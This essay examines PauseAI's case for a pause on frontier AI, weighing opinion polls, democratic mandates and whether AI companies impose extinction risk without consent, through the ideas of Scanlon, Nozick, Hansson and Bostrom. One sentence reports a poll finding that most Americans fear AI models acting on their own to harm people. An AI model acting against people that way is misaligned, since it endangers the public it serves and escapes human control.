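Many people who want AI slowed have reasons other than extinction. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A pause on training more powerful general systems would probably not help him, since PauseAI exempts narrow systems. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority.

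But about as many wanted keeping AI under human control to be a high priority, and CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so the public cares about more than jobs. Voters usually support a policy for mixed reasons, which becomes a problem when PauseAI cites the whole majority as support for a measure that addresses only some of those reasons.

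The salience of AI, meaning how much it matters to voters compared with other issues, was very low in 2023. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which drew on some 28 surveys, reported that less than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. When pollsters listed AI beside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, people were less concerned about AI.

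Salience has probably risen since then, though the evidence is indirect and much of it concerns data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that 70% of voters in a Fox News poll opposed having one built in their community. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Democrats considering a run for president in 2028 avoided endorsing Sanders's call to pause AI itself, presumably because they thought they would lose little by staying silent. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic House nomination in Michigan partly by speaking to fears about data centres, does want a pause on both data centres and AI models.

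PauseAI answers that it exists to solve the problem of low salience, by building the constituency that da Rui and Fournes describe. In saying so, it concedes that most poll respondents are not yet pressing for anything. Pollsters writing for the American magazine The Argument suggested in 2026 that a crisis might raise AI's salience quickly. They pointed to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. Current polls may therefore understate how voters would respond to a serious AI accident, although people do not always stand by votes they cast soon after a shock.

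### Opinion outside the United States

PauseAI wants a rule for every country, and its polls page includes some polls from outside the United States. In Britain, 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favour outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI, which is stronger support for PauseAI's position than most American polls show. About 80% of Australians call AI risk a global priority. In Germany, only 14% expect AI to have a positive influence on the world, while 40% expect a negative influence and 40% a mixed one, but these answers don't show whether people want a pause.

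These countries are all rich and Western. Together with the United States and the Netherlands, which is also on the page, they have less than 7% of the world's population. Research in general has the same gap. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI, relies mainly on polling from North America and Europe.

The polling firm Ipsos has asked people in many countries whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In results published in 2022, 78% in China and 71% in India agreed, compared with 35% in the United States. By 2024 the figure had risen to 83% in China and 39% in the United States. Ipsos's online samples in China and India overrepresent city dwellers and graduates, and a person can like AI products and still want a pause on superintelligence. Even so, the results are no reason to assume that an American or British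 majority extends to the two most populous countries. PauseAI can claim that majorities in several democracies are concerned, but it has no evidence of a worldwide majority.

### From a majority to a mandate

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) calls the public's preference for strong oversight "a clear mandate" for policymakers and industry leaders. PauseAI is more careful and treats the mandate as something it still has to build.

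Even winning an election gives a weaker mandate than politicians claim. Robert Dahl argued in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that votes for a candidate cannot show which of the candidate's policies the voters wanted. Polls are better at showing this, since pollsters can ask about one policy at a time. But an election transfers power, and voters know that the result will bind them. Someone who answers a pollster's question about AI has not authorised anyone to do anything, and may not have thought about the matter before or since. A poll majority is a good reason for a government to propose a pause and for a parliament to vote on one, but it does not replace the vote. Whether even a voted majority may decide for the people who object is a separate question.

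Deliberation can address some of the weaknesses of polls. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Between 74% and 81% found the supporting arguments convincing, and between 60% and 64% found the opposing ones convincing. After considering both sides, 74% favoured working towards the treaty. This is encouraging for PauseAI because it suggests that people can still support an international ban on a dangerous use of AI after hearing the arguments against it. However, the result may not apply to a pause, which would require giving up far more than a weapons ban.

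A citizens' assembly gives its members days or weeks to hear experts and argue with one another, but what it shows about public opinion depends on how organisers choose them. The assembly that followed the London march of February 2026 drew on people who had turned up, so it could develop the marchers' ideas but not show what other Londoners would think. The People's Panel on AI, which the campaign group Connected by Data organised in Britain in November 2023, had eleven members selected at random to reflect the population of England. It recommended a global governing body for AI, among other things. Eleven people are too few to estimate national opinion, but they had not volunteered out of enthusiasm for a cause.

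Ireland is a fuller example of how deliberation can lead to a mandate. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 the public approved the constitutional change in a referendum by 66% to 34%. The authority for the change came from the referendum, because the assembly's recommendation was not binding. PauseAI could ask parliaments to start the same process for AI, with both a pause and mandatory safety standards on the agenda. It would have to accept that the assembly's members might prefer the standards, as the voters in June 2026 did.

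## Are AI companies imposing a risk without consent?

Voters who prefer safety rules to a pause may still have a complaint against AI companies if those companies are endangering them without permission. PauseAI makes this complaint often. Da Rui and Fournes write that some of the companies and states in the AI race are "prepared to gamble everyone's lives". In a 2023 article, Barten and Meindertsma argued that continuing without a pause means "literally betting our lives" on the companies solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he could understand why a company head who expected success would accept some danger, but he objected that nobody else had a say.

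Holly Elmore criticizes the common assumption among technologists that developers may build whatever they want until somebody finds a compelling reason to stop them. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says governments should stop the work first and let it continue once they know it is safe. PauseAI has formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, according to the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *pauseai has officially disendorsed pauseai us*.

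The complaint amounts to this argument:

1. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to a grave risk.
2. Most of the people exposed have not agreed to the risk, and none of them can escape it.
3. Nobody may impose such a risk without the consent of those exposed, or authorisation from a public body that answers to them.
4. AI companies have neither.
5. Therefore AI companies are wronging the people they expose.

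### The aeroplane with a 14% chance of crashing

In its FAQ, PauseAI supports the first premise with an analogy. It asks readers to imagine being invited to test a new aeroplane whose engineers think it has a 14% chance of crashing. The answer ends, "Right now, we're all boarding the AI plane." The 14% is the mean of researchers' estimates. PauseAI gives the median, 5%, in the same answer but leaves it out of the analogy.

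The figure probably comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The 2023 survey also included more direct questions. The mean answer was 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 14.4% for extinction within a century, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). A minority of very high answers raises these means. The medians varied less. According to AI Impacts, the median was 5% on every version of the question except one, where it was 10%.

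Even the median estimate of 5% is nearly 700,000 times the risk of dying on a commercial flight. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimated that risk at about 1 in 13.7 million per passenger boarding between 2018 and 2022. Evan Dawson, who interviewed Elmore for WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), said he would not board a plane with even a 1 in 50 chance of crashing. He attributed that estimate of the chance of extinction to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

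A bigger problem with the analogy is that aircraft engineers have test flights and decades of accident records to base their estimates on, while nobody has such records for superintelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Inside an AI company, "10%" may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* of "baseless speculation" about extinction with no mechanism specified. Estimates also differ between groups. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters, who have good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while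 AI experts gave 3%.

A newer survey of researchers seems more reassuring. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately didn't ask for probabilities, so a respondent who worried most about job losses could also have put the chance of extinction at 5%. Only about 8% of those invited replied, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024.

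The surveys also cover all future AI, while a company is responsible for the models it builds. Barten and Meindertsma quote Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, as saying he had never met anyone in an AI lab who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1%. Humanity has survived the several generations of models trained since 2023, but that would be likely even if each generation had carried a 1% risk of extinction.

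So nobody has established the size of the risk. But the first premise needs only a credible chance of catastrophe, and some of the people taking that chance believe it is real. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. Someone who believes that estimate cannot dismiss the premise by saying that the surveys are unreliable.

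In a clip that Dawson played, Amodei argued that Anthropic would achieve nothing by stopping, because the other American companies would carry on, and that if they stopped too, China would win. Elmore replied that Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, so American advances help Chinese companies advance too. Even if Amodei is right, several companies can together impose a risk that none of them could remove by stopping alone. That makes it less fair to blame only Anthropic, but it is also a reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

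### When may anyone impose a risk?

Drivers expose pedestrians to a small chance of death, and airliners endanger the people beneath them. If everyone put at risk had to consent, nobody could drive or fly. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took this problem seriously in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) because he believed that individuals have very strong rights against harm. He could not find a natural probability at which a risk begins to violate those rights. He was willing to allow many risky activities if those responsible compensated their victims, but he thought some were too dangerous or too frightening for compensation to be enough. If AI caused human extinction, compensation would be impossible because no one would be left to pay or receive it.

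In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Pedestrians cannot reasonably reject a principle that permits careful driving, because a ban on everything that might injure someone would restrict everybody's life, including theirs. In Scanlon's view, a low probability of harm does not weaken the victim's complaint, but it does affect how much care the driver must take. An AI company would therefore have to take precautions that match the danger, and PauseAI argues that nobody yet knows what those would be.

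Scanlon also denies that small benefits to many people can outweigh a grave harm to one. He imagines a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful shocks. He argues that rescuers must not wait for a World Cup match to finish, however many millions would have their viewing interrupted. By the same reasoning, more convenient software could not excuse a company for taking too few precautions against killing people. Cures for fatal diseases might excuse it, because the people who would die without them have equally serious complaints.

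In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, though other considerations can override it. Under his test, exposing a person to risk is acceptable only if it is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Road traffic roughly passes this test, since pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries and can become drivers.

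Frontier AI fits this test badly. A few companies build the strongest systems, and ordinary people impose no comparable risk on them in return. Investigators can learn from a plane crash, which kills hundreds at most, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. People who live under a flight path can in principle move, but they could not escape a superintelligence by moving. The benefits are also uneven. Barten and Meindertsma contrast Altman's wishes for a superintelligence with those of a textile worker in Bangladesh, who would face the same risk of death but be much less sure of sharing in the gains.

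Nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases share some of these features, but that hardly shows that such risks need no permission. However, Hansson's test would allow companies to proceed without everyone's consent within a fair system, so the third premise is plausible only if public authorisation can stand in for individual consent.

### A 1 in 10,000 chance and 800,000 deaths

Not all PauseAI supporters demand zero risk. In an online debate about joining the movement, one supporter guessed that a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction might be acceptable for each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models, given the benefits of AI. In a population of eight billion, that risk equals 800,000 expected deaths, and a critic was astonished that anyone campaigning for a pause would accept so many. But that figure is an average over a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that nobody dies and a 1 in 10,000 chance that everybody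 does. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

The supporter's defence was that AI could also save lives by making other catastrophes less likely and curing the diseases of old age. Malaria killed about 608,000 people in 2022, so a model that ended malaria sixteen months early would save roughly 800,000 lives. At the researchers' median estimate of 5%, the expected death toll is 400 million, more than six years of deaths from all causes at the 2023 rate. Another participant in the debate would accept a pause only if the chance of doom were above about one in three.

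The Stanford economist Charles Jones derived a similar number in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). If AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, another year of AI is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). Jones estimates that people now value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, and this ratio rises as they get richer because they have more to lose.

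If the benefit of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer (logarithmic utility), the ratio reaches ten after 40 years, when the cumulative chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the benefit falls somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. So a modest disagreement about how much people gain from becoming richer changes the acceptable risk about eightfold.

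*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly examines what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth. Such calculations can show that a gamble would be good for a typical person, but not that a company has the right to take it on that person's behalf, just as good odds don't give a surgeon the right to operate on an unwilling patient.

### Have elected governments consented?

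The companies can reply that elected governments know about the danger and let them continue. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 29 September President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

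A government that forces a model off the market and then lets it return has made a decision about that model. This counts against the fourth premise, because the companies concerned did have some public permission, though only to release particular products. No official had to find that training a stronger system would be safe, as American regulators must before they license a nuclear reactor, and Congress has never voted on whether to accept a chance of extinction. A government authorises a risk, rather than merely tolerating it, when a body with the power to refuse has examined the risk and agreed to it. By that standard, the United States has authorised some models but only tolerated the race to build their successors. Britain has come a little closer to authorising the race, since its government considered a bill to ban superintelligence and declined to support it.

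Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes Amodei's wish to "arm democracies with AI" and objects that the companies are acting without the people's consent. The objection would still hold for most of the world even if Congress voted for the race, because people such as textile workers in Bangladesh have no vote in American elections.

International law gives her some support. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a British Columbia smelter that damaged farmland in Washington State. It ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The ruling required clear evidence of injury, which nobody can supply for extinction in advance, but it contradicts the idea that one country's permission is enough for its neighbours. Other governments' silence is weak evidence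 of consent, since most of them could not stop an American company if they tried.

### Does using AI count as consent?

Many people who worry about AI use it every day, and their subscriptions help pay for stronger models. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, takes a standard of consent from research on human subjects, where participants must understand the risks, agree freely and be able to withdraw. Chatbot users meet none of these conditions for the risk of extinction. Few know what company leaders say about the danger, some use AI only because their employer expects it, and cancelling a subscription does not make anyone safer.

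David Hume made the last point about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Philosophers had claimed that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume replied that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

Using today's models also doesn't mean agreeing to the training of future ones. A passenger who buys a ticket helps to finance the airline's next aircraft without volunteering for the test flight. Heavy use shows that people value existing AI, but PauseAI says its proposal would keep almost all of it legal.

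### What a pause would cost people who oppose it

A pause would also impose losses on people who never agreed to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread fear of AI catastrophe, argues against long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary mortality. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, then building it lengthens the average life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

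The calculation depends on an extraordinary benefit and counts only people who already exist. Many of Bostrom's models favour moving quickly towards superintelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment, rather than simply racing. Still, he exposes a weakness in the aeroplane analogy, which assumes that people who refuse to board are safe on the ground. About 167,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if AI had produced a cure sooner.

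Meindertsma's point that a pause is reversible does not address the harm to patients who die while waiting for a treatment. When Dawson raised the hope of a cancer cure, Elmore answered that developers who wanted one would "start with cancer". That is a fair reply for narrow medical systems, which PauseAI would exempt, but it does little to address the loss of discoveries that people expect from a general system able to do the work of a whole research institute.

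PauseAI has a better answer, which is that endangering people is different from failing to rescue them. Surgery endangers only the patient who agrees to it, whereas developing advanced AI would also endanger healthy people who haven't agreed. Dying people may risk their own lives for a cure, but their illness doesn't entitle them to endanger anyone else.

But a pause would do more than withhold help, because governments would forcibly stop people who were willing to provide it. Nozick thought that those who ban a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate the people whom the ban disadvantages, such as people with epilepsy who are banned from driving. He thought they would owe nothing to someone who wanted to play Russian roulette on strangers. PauseAI sees AI development as Russian roulette, a comparison Bostrom explicitly rejects. Governments could partly meet Nozick's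 requirement by spending heavily on medical research during a pause, though no amount of money would compensate a person who died before the pause ended.

### Consent or majority rule?

PauseAI appeals both to the missing consent of individuals and to majority support, but these appeals conflict. Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) explains why individual consent works badly for collective decisions. In medicine each patient can refuse treatment, but a similar right to refuse a new factory or power station would give every resident a veto. If everyone exposed to AI had a veto, one objector could stop the AI race, whatever the polls showed. A patient hoping for a cure from AI could likewise veto the pause. If both were vetoed, the status quo would continue, which at present is the race.

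If majority support is enough to authorise a pause, it could also authorise the AI race. Most Americans want AI development slowed, but most people in China and India see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, so a worldwide vote could favour either one.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested a compromise in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), an economic study of voting rules. The more people who must agree to a decision, the less harm it is likely to do to those who are outvoted, but the harder it is to reach. More serious harms therefore justify higher thresholds. On this principle, building a superintelligence might require the agreement of at least two-thirds of the world's people, while stopping it might require only a simple majority. PauseAI's proposal to let a large enough coalition of countries block deployment would have much the same effect.

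A higher threshold for building favours stopping, however. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of deciding between two options that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, favours neither option and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Favouring stopping therefore needs a further justification, and PauseAI's is that extinction is irreversible. The patients in Bostrom's argument can answer that their deaths are irreversible too, so choosing a voting rule still requires settling the argument about the risk.

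PauseAI could make its complaint consistent by no longer demanding everyone's consent and instead objecting that no sufficiently representative body has authorised the race. It would then have to accept that such a body might approve the race. But under its treaty proposal, developers would have to show that a superintelligence was safe no matter how many people had voted to build it.
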